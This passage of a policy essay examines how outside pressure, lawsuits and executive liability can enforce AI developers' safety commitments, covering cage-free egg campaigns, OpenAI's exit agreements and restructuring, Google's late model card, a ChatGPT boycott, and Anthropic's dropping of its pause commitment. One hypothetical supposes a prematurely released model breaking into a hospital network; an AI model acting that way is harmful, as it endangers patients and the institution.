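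This makes small legal penalties more worrying. If the law is almost the only thing that deters companies from harming strangers, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation leaves very little deterrence.

Customers sometimes punish a company for harming other people. Johnson's 2017 draft cites evidence that BP's fuel sales and margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. The spill was on the news every night, but customers have nothing to see when an AI company skips a safety test.

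### Protests and share prices

The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested whether investors react to protest. For 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, they compared the company's share price with a prediction based on its past performance. From 20 days before the protest to five days after it, the shares did about 1% worse than predicted on average. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other big company news, such as layoffs or earnings reports, the shortfall shrank to 0.4% and was borderline statistically significant.

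Shares did about four percentage points worse after protests over the treatment of workers than after protests on most other subjects, and about five and a half points worse after protests over the treatment of consumers. Environmental protests had no such extra effect. The work on false accounts and pollution shows the same pattern, in which investors worry when the people a company depends on are angry.

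Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further loss of about 0.1%, but calling for a boycott made no detectable difference. Companies that the press had already covered heavily lost less, perhaps because investors had already made up their minds about them. The leading AI developers are among the most heavily covered companies.

At Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation after its first day of trading, a 0.4% fall in the share price would be a loss of $7 billion. But that is a paper loss, borne mostly by shareholders who cannot outvote the founders, and King and Soule did not measure whether the companies changed their conduct afterwards. Campaigns with a specific demand can help show whether companies do.

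### How campaigners won cage-free pledges and policed them

Between 2015 and 2018, animal welfare groups persuaded almost all of the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The campaigns gave food companies something to lose by keeping hens in cages, even though we would expect from the research on pollution that they had little to lose, because hens aren't their customers.

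Animal welfare groups worked on one company at a time. Some offered advice and friendly meetings, while others prepared petitions, demonstrations and embarrassing advertisements in case the company refused. They almost always demanded that the company buy only cage-free eggs by a stated year. A company that agreed could expect the campaign against it to end, and the groups then targeted its competitors.

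The groups then monitored compliance. Their coalition, the Open Wing Alliance, tracks more than 1,600 regional and national policies in a public database, and its members press companies to report progress as deadlines approach, according to Truthout's *Corporate Cage-Free Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability*. The Humane League's *Fair and Fowl* (2025) names the best company in each sector and lists the "worst of the worst". Companies therefore know who will check their progress, by what standard and when the results will be published.

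Sarfas reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that by mid-2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of cage-free egg pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before. No set of AI safety commitments has a record close to that.

The 92% figure makes the campaigns look more successful than they were, though, for several reasons. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. Much of the evidence is therefore the companies' own word. A small restaurant chain counts as much as a giant supermarket. California and several other states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies had to change regardless of their pledges. The figure also excludes the largest wave of pledges, more than 1,000 of which fell due in 2025.

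That wave has gone less smoothly. Kroger, one of America's largest grocers, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. In June, The Humane League (2026) announced a campaign against Harris Teeter, a chain that Kroger owns. By late 2026 campaigners were confronting Kroger's chief executive on video, and Animal Equality complains in *Greg Foran* (2026) that he had nothing to say. Some food manufacturers reached 100% cage-free, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods fell short, according to Ohlemeier's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026).

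Other companies have tried to drop their pledges quietly. The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* accuses six global brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of abandoning their pledges, and says some of them deleted the deadlines from their websites or stopped reporting progress. The campaigners noticed because they had kept their own record of each promise, but some companies still have not complied.

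### Why eggs are easier than AI

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, deliberately copied this model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, previously worked on The Humane League's corporate campaigns, and its tracker of AI companies' promises serves much the same purpose as the database of egg pledges.

A campaign big enough to make a food company give in could be far too small to make an AI developer delay a frontier model. The food company can predict fairly well what giving in and resisting would each cost. Cage-free eggs, for example, raise the price of one ingredient, usually by a modest percentage, so the company can easily calculate the annual cost. It gives in if the campaign threatens to cost it more than that in lost sales and management time. An AI developer that delays a model to finish its tests may permanently lose customers and investors to a rival, and nobody can estimate the maximum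 loss.

Competition can also help campaigners. If a few weeks' lead is worth billions, a developer could lose billions when it is set back a few weeks because senior researchers resign or a large customer switches to a rival. A developer in a close race therefore has more to fear from a small disruption than a monopolist would. Most campaigns can't cause such a disruption, so they don't benefit from this.

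A more practical problem is how to word the demand. Adequate testing of a model's ability to help make weapons cannot be described in a sentence as simple as "only cage-free eggs by 2025", which anyone can understand. If campaigners settle for a promise to test "as appropriate", they will have no way to tell whether the company has broken it.

Some AI commitments are nevertheless a lot like egg pledges. Publishing a safety report on the day a model comes out takes little effort, and it barely delays the release if the company has done the tests. Outsiders can also check it by comparing dates. Campaigns should work best on commitments of this kind and worst on promises to hold back a valuable model.

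### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI quickly backed down in 2024 over the exit contracts that had put Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the contracts in Vox and revealed that departing staff had to keep even their promise of silence secret. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. On 23 May OpenAI began telling former staff that it would not take back their equity and that most of them were free to speak.

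Any court would have taken far longer than six days, and press coverage is by far the best explanation for the timing, but the company was also under other pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had led the team working on controlling future AI systems, had resigned that week, and Leike had publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. The agreements were also legally doubtful, since federal rules forbid companies to stop staff from reporting possible securities violations.

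This case also fits the research well. OpenAI had wronged its own staff, whom it needed and its rivals wanted to hire. It said it had never taken anyone's shares, so backing down meant giving up almost nothing. The agreements had silenced the people best placed to report a broken safety commitment, though they did not break one themselves. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

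### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and had agreed in Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments. TechCrunch and Fortune ran critical stories in early April. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed one on 28 April.

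Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It may therefore have planned to publish the card all along, and the press coverage may only have sped it up, but nobody outside Google can tell. Critics also complained that the first card left out most of what they wanted to know, so the coverage may not have made the card any more informative.

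The pressure continued after the card came out. Protesters from the group PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and in August sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. This did not prevent a similar episode in February 2026, when Google upgraded its Deep Think mode a week before publishing a model card that covered it.

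### OpenAI's revised restructuring

A nonprofit board has controlled OpenAI's business from the start, on the theory that directors with no duty to maximise profit could put safety first. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Former staff, Nobel laureates and Californian charities objected, and in April 2025 a group of them published an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

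OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered more, because they supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the whole transaction. Elon Musk was also suing to stop it. The campaign mainly helped by giving the attorneys general a reason to act and a ready-made legal argument. The letter would probably have achieved little if it had been addressed only to Altman.

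Investors were pushing the other way. The Japanese group SoftBank had made part of a planned $30 billion investment depend on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, while the nonprofit held about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's board. Almost the same people sit on both boards, so critics doubt that the nonprofit will ever overrule the business.

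Campaigners also faced legal pressure. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Whatever the motive, answering a subpoena is a heavy burden for a group with a handful of staff, and other small groups will take that into account before criticising such a rich company.

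### The boycott of ChatGPT

At the end of February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow unrestricted use of its model. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply its own models for classified work. A boycott called QuitGPT, which had started a few weeks earlier over a large donation by OpenAI's president to a group that supports President Trump, then grew quickly. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

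Altman conceded within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI added language against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract.

By early March the organisers claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, though they counted people who had only signed up or shared the message. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million, or about 1.8% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it had reported for 2025. The actual loss must have been much lower, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Even a tenth of the $360 million would be 36 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

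The new language can't be attributed to the boycott alone, because employees also objected. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal. OpenAI's lawyers may also have wanted clearer terms.

The episode shows how easily some customers will switch when a close substitute is readily available. It is less encouraging as a model for enforcing safety commitments, because people were angry about war, surveillance and party politics, subjects on which millions already have opinions. No comparable number has ever left a chatbot over a missing evaluation, and the customers who left for Claude moved to a company that had just dropped its own promise to pause.

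### A warning on the eve of a share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, many of them added after trading began.

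Anthropic does not appear to have changed any safety policy in response by early December, although it was selling $81 billion of shares and had good reason to care what investors thought. The sale went ahead, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week, then recovered strongly by early December. Nobody could detect an effect of 0.4% among swings that large, and there was no earlier market price to compare with.

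Investors had several reasons not to react to the statement. The prospectus had already warned them about human extinction, so the statement gave them little new information. Most of them had probably placed their orders before it appeared. Most important, the signers said that Anthropic was endangering the public by moving too fast, and an investor who cares only about returns could see that speed as a reason to buy.

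The statement may have reached other people who matter more, since legislators and regulators read such lists of names, as do the engineers whom Anthropic attracts partly through its reputation for caution. If some of those engineers choose another employer, the effect will appear slowly and nobody will be able to trace it to a single statement.

### When staff protest

Staff are the outsiders whose departure would hurt a developer most, and they often care about strangers in a way that customers don't. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when protest inside the company was much weaker.

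OpenAI's staff showed their power more dramatically in November 2023, after the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he returned within five days. But the staff used their power against the directors who were meant to check the company, when many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at over $80 billion.

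Employees who own shares lose money when their company slows down. Staff also disagree among themselves, and those most worried about safety tend to resign, which leaves fewer people inside to protest next time. A collective demand for rules that would bind every developer, like the July 2026 staff letter on pacing AI development, is easier to sign because such rules wouldn't make one employer fall behind the others.

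### Whether pressure produces anything but gestures

Some critics think campaigns like these mostly produce empty gestures. They argue that a developer under pressure will publish a safety document or design an elaborate corporate structure because these cost little and the company can discard them once they conflict with profit. Worse, such gestures may persuade legislators that the problem is being dealt with. Critics who made this case in 2024 pointed out that Meta had published no safety framework and did not seem to have suffered for it.

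The record supports much of this. Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control, but investors got most of what they wanted. None of the campaigns described here made a developer withhold a model, which is the most demanding step a safety commitment can require.

But a symbolic commitment can become useful later. Meta did publish a safety framework in February 2025, in time for the deadline governments had set in Seoul. California then gave such documents legal force, so text a company wrote to quiet its critics can now support a lawsuit. The egg pledges also began as mere promises, and most companies kept them because somebody continued to check for ten years.

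Small concessions can also make serious breaches easier to punish. OpenAI gave up little by releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements, but they could then tell reporters and legislators what they had seen inside the company. When a developer publishes a model card on time, watchdogs can compare it with the developer's safety framework. Campaigners who can't force a developer to delay a model can still force it to disclose more information, which regulators and plaintiffs can use.

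Even with better demands, campaigns have the drawback that they tend to target well-known companies that have made promises, because apparent hypocrisy attracts more attention than indifference to safety. Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and four months later more than 1,000 people signed a statement singling it out as unsafe. The signers may have been right about Anthropic, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had all failed the same index without attracting a statement of that size.

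## Penalties for executives instead of companies

Campaigners, plaintiffs and regulators have mostly targeted AI companies, but the people who run a company make its decisions, while its shareholders bear most of any fine. Suppose a manager gets a $500,000 bonus for launching a model on time and owns 0.001% of the company's shares. A $1.5 billion fine on the company costs that manager about $15,000, so the manager still gains about $485,000 from launching on time, even if the fine is certain.

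Personal penalties could deter executives who lose little when their company is fined. A company can often reimburse an executive's fine or insure against it, but it can't serve the executive's prison sentence or lift a ban on holding office. The argument is weaker for founders, who may own enough of the company to lose a lot when it is fined. For example, a founder with a 2% stake would lose $30 million from a $1.5 billion fine.

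### How the law picks out an executive

Suppose a chief executive releases a model before staff finish a promised test of how well it can hack. Laws for other industries would assign responsibility for that decision in quite different ways.

American food and drug law is the strictest on executives. John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, and had delegated sanitation to others when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The trial court fined him $50 on each of five counts, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. Under the opinion, excerpted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *White-Collar Crimes* (2016), senior officers must seek out violations and set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors needn't show that an officer knew of the violation, only that the officer had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct it. An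 officer who was powerless to do so has a defence.

Under an AI law modelled on this responsible corporate officer doctrine, or Park doctrine, the chief executive could be guilty without knowing that the test was unfinished. Few other laws allow this. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both name "any responsible corporate officer", but the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes that most environmental crimes still require proof of a guilty state of mind.

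The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. Neither can later say that the accounts were someone else's job. If they knowingly certify a false report, they face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if they do it wilfully. The crime is signing the false certificate, so a similar law would not apply to the chief executive in the example unless it required a signed statement that the test was complete. An early version of California's SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, would have required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed the perjury provision before passing the bill.

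Britain's senior managers regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that bank executives sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. Banks now have to assign set responsibilities to named managers and record them in written statements, which Withers' *Senior Managers And Certification Regime* (2016) describes. Regulators can fine or ban a manager for misconduct in his or her area if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, declines to define those steps in full because no list could cover every situation, according to its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*.

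One British case looks a lot like a premature model release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure its supplier was ready. An AI regulator with the same powers could ask whoever was responsible for testing what they had done to get the hacking test finished.

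Bonus recovery takes away an executive's financial gain. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, the federal securities regulator can make a chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses and share-sale profits if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if neither was at fault. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have also required listed companies to reclaim excess incentive pay from executives after such a correction, and the companies may not reimburse them.

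Skipping a safety test doesn't change the company's accounts, so neither rule would cost the chief executive anything. But a legislature could make AI companies hold back launch bonuses for a few years and cancel them if the launch broke the company's safety framework. That would deter the manager who plans to collect $500,000 and leave.

### How often executives pay

American prosecutors rarely use the Park doctrine. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) found that prosecutors had charged only 13 drug and device executives under it since 2000, fewer than one a year. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. In all but three cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved, which the doctrine doesn't require. A ten-year review by the law firm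 Skadden (2018) also found that prosecutors preferred to charge officers who allegedly knew about the violations.

A misdemeanour under this law carries at most a year in prison, and Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) reported that defendants had typically received only probation. Some later sentences were harsher. Two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, got three months each after a salmonella outbreak, although they argued that they hadn't known their eggs were contaminated. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017). Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020) covered the sentencing of the former chief executive of Indivior, which makes a treatment for opioid addiction.

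Exclusion from an industry may frighten executives more than a short prison sentence. Three former executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, had to pay nearly $35 million, and the government excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that the exclusion also extends to any company that employs an excluded person, which makes it very hard for that person to find a job in the field. Frontier AI developers that want government contracts would be just as wary of hiring someone the government had excluded.

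The British regime has a better reputation than its enforcement record would suggest. In a Bank of England (2020) survey of 140 firms, about 95% reported a positive effect on individual behaviour (Regulation Tomorrow, 2020), though firms have good reason to sound positive when answering their own regulator. The banks' trade association surveyed 60 senior managers and found that senior managers had become more cautious, but it found less evidence of change among other staff (Mondaq). After five years of the regime, the law firm WilmerHale (2021) saw little sign that regulators had made much use of it to punish individuals. If the surveys are right, either the threat of punishment was enough to change behaviour or managers behave better once they know exactly what they are responsible for.

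Executives are much more likely to lose their jobs than to go to prison. Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied federal enforcement against 788 firms that had misstated their finances. The firms fired 93% of the executives whom the authorities held responsible, according to *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013). That figure excludes anyone the authorities never identified.

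### What managers say they would do

Researchers can't easily watch executives decide whether to break the law, but they can describe a manager who breaks it and ask people how likely they would be to do the same. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996) did this, mostly with business students, in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*. The threat of legal or social penalties mainly deterred people who saw little morally wrong with the offence. People who thought it very wrong had apparently already ruled it out, regardless of the penalties. Respondents were also more willing to offend if they expected the offence to benefit themselves or the company.

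In *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007) then gave scenarios about price-fixing, bribery and illegal emissions to 78 managers, many of them also studying for business degrees. For price-fixing, 60% admitted to at least a 10% chance of doing what the manager in the scenario did. Moral judgement directly affected managers' willingness to offend, and so did consequences they expected even if the authorities never caught them, such as losing their job or their family's respect. The threat of legal action had no direct effect, but the law seemed to work indirectly, by shaping what managers thought was wrong and how they expected others to react. An order from a supervisor made them more willing to offend.

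The 2013 study gives more support to personal penalties. Simpson and colleagues asked 161 people, most of them involved in environmental decisions at work, about ignoring a regulator's order and releasing toxic waste into a river. They scored how likely and how serious each person thought an arrest or personal lawsuit would be. Each one-point rise in that score cut the odds of being willing to offend by 43%. A one-point rise in a similar score for informal consequences, such as losing colleagues' respect, cut the odds by 51%.

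Fear of personal penalties also had a stronger and more consistent effect than fear of penalties on the company. This is the most direct support for punishing executives, but the result is not robust. The same people tended to fear both kinds of penalty, and neither fear had a significant effect in a model that included both. The Campbell review also found no significant effect from punitive sanctions against individuals.

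Career ambition had the opposite effect. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely the offence was to advance their career, and each extra point raised the odds of offending by 22%. Five extra points multiply the odds by about 2.7, which more than cancels the effect of a one-unit rise in feared penalties. All of these results rely on what people say, and only 12% of the people invited into the larger of the two groups surveyed logged in.

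Moral beliefs could lead people at an AI company to keep a safety commitment or to break it. An engineer who thinks that skipping a test could get people killed doesn't need the threat of a penalty to keep the commitment. But a chief executive may sincerely believe that releasing early is right, perhaps because a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead. Conscience won't stop that executive from breaking the commitment, so the threat of a penalty has to be enough on its own.

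### AI laws and the proposed new offence

No AI safety law in force in California or the European Union appears to penalise executives for a broken commitment. China comes closer because its rules on generative AI rely on cybersecurity and data laws that let officials fine the managers directly responsible for a violation. But those laws weren't written to enforce safety frameworks. Laws against deception can sometimes make executives liable if they controlled the deception, but California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names no executive.

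That attack prompted a proposal for a new crime. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) adapts a British offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud and it had no reasonable procedures to stop them. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed the system and deployed it, even if only for internal use. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

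Suppose the model released before its hacking test was finished breaks into a hospital's network and does enough damage to cross the threshold. Once prosecutors had traced the attack to the model, the company would have to explain why releasing it was reasonable. Its safety framework would weaken that defence by showing that the company had thought the test necessary. The defence might still succeed if other tests had covered the same danger. Slabe suggests that if it failed, a court could order the company to withdraw the model or run a supervised compliance programme.

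The chief executive would not be convicted. Slabe argues that a conviction still reaches officers through their careers and reputations, but company fines already exert the same indirect pressure. Even a reckless release would not be an offence if the model harmed nobody. Slabe would leave lapses such as a missed reporting deadline or a skipped audit to regulators, who could punish them without proving anyone's state of mind.

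A legislature could add a separate offence for company officers. Under some Australian workplace manslaughter laws, an officer can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. An AI offence modelled on these laws would apply only after a death, so it would do little about a skipped safety test that had no visible consequences.

### Who would end up taking the blame

Even if such an offence existed, prosecutors might not use it. *No Walk in the Park* (Wasserstein and Ellison, 2022) argues that it is wrong to prosecute people who took no part in a violation and didn't know about it. The medical journal editorial it responds to suggested that jurors may feel the same way and that prosecutors may avoid such cases for that reason. Jurors may also struggle with highly technical evidence, as van Rooij and Fine point out. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the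 first chief executive charged under Sarbanes–Oxley, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Regulators who can fine or ban an executive without a jury avoid part of this problem, so a ban is probably a more certain penalty than prison.

Blame can also fall on junior staff. An American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison over software that cheated emissions tests. Prosecutors also charged the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany and never stood trial in the United States. In an AI company, the engineer who signs off a shortened test leaves more evidence than the executive who wanted it shortened. Managers in the surveys were more willing to break the law when a supervisor told them to, so punishing only the engineer would leave the person who applied the pressure unpunished. The Park doctrine and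 the British regime both reduce this risk by tying liability to authority.

Another worry is that executives will stop writing things down or asking questions. This worry is stronger when prosecutors have to prove what an executive knew than under the Park doctrine, where ignorance is no defence. If executives need to show that they took reasonable steps, their records become their best evidence, and their lawyers will tell them to keep more. They may still discuss their real doubts only by phone and keep records that look good to the regulator, in which case investigators would depend more on whistleblowers.

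Personal liability may also lead careful people to refuse executive jobs. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found that after India made independent directors personally liable for corporate wrongdoing, people became less willing to serve, especially at companies with a high risk of litigation. An AI company's head of safety would have particular reason to worry, because the law might hold them responsible for testing even if the chief executive could overrule them. It would then punish the person most likely to have objected. Legislators could avoid this by holding liable whoever has the final say on a release and protecting anyone who objected in writing. That protection would also give executives a good reason to record their objections.

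## Weakening the promise instead of keeping it

An executive who fears punishment for breaking a safety commitment can avoid it by weakening the commitment first. If outsiders punish breaches but companies don't have to promise anything, companies will promise less, and the public could end up with weaker commitments than it had before enforcement. This is the strongest objection to outside pressure, because larger and more certain penalties give companies more reason to weaken their commitments. The best test of this objection so far is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause.

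### What Anthropic promised before and after

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

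The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

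On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0.

| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a model's abilities | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic has no duty to hold back |
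| State-backed thieves may target a very capable model | Much stronger security required | Much stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| A model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards required | ASL-3 safeguards still required |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains two promises to delay models that could dramatically speed up research, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay its model until it has done so. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but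 need not delay.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. These reports are useful to outsiders, since METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence by reviewing them. But outsiders no longer have a clear limit to check the company against. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without such limits, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

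Anthropic softened the change a little in April by adding that it might pause in other cases too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases but does not have to.

The loss began to matter in practice in November, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the old policy, reaching an earlier version of that threshold would have required Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed thieves or pause. Anthropic may not have reached the earlier threshold, because that one concerned what a model could already do, while the November finding rested on what Anthropic expected of future models. Whether it did no longer matters much, because meeting the new threshold creates no general duty to pause.

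### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Federal politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic would also later need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. RAND, a research institute, had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

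Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the policy change was a U-turn. Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

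Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a reason that matters more for deterrence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

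Any heavy penalty can have this effect when the company gathers the evidence against itself. Anthropic responded by removing the penalty. It could instead have let an outside organisation decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, though few are equipped to do so.

Karnofsky also gives good evidence that the old promise changed the company's behaviour. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) without a policy very like this one. But he thinks most of the pressure came from everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal. He expects embarrassment and bad performance reviews to create enough of that pressure in future.

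The argument against pausing alone is plausible but easy to abuse, because it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and any developer can believe that about itself. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The old exception already covered much of that situation, since it let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a rival went ahead without them. Mowshowitz argues that the real change is Anthropic's new willingness to cross a threshold first.

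### The charge of broken faith

Anthropic avoided a breach by changing the commitment before acting against it. It explained the change publicly, as it had agreed to do in Seoul. But the new policy fits badly with its other Seoul promise, to hold back any model whose risks it could not bring under its thresholds.

Critics mainly object to what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should still face consequences for having used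 it to win people's trust.

The academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but did not accept that it had made regulation less likely. He also thought the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

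A safety commitment brings a company goodwill and recruits as soon as it is announced, while the burden of keeping it may come years later. If withdrawing has no consequences, a company can enjoy the benefits and leave before then, so some reputational penalty makes sense. But Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. Companies that watched the reaction to Anthropic may likewise decide to promise less from the start. Mowshowitz is also right to reply that people's anger was the only thing enforcing the commitment.

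Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company won't keep. They worry that other developers will use Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without publishing anything like its risk reports. OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception for rivals' conduct in April 2025.

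### A thinner document for California

Competition explains the end of the pause commitment better than the law does, because SB 53 never applied to that commitment. The way Anthropic kept the commitment outside the law is better evidence than its end that enforcement leads companies to weaken their promises.

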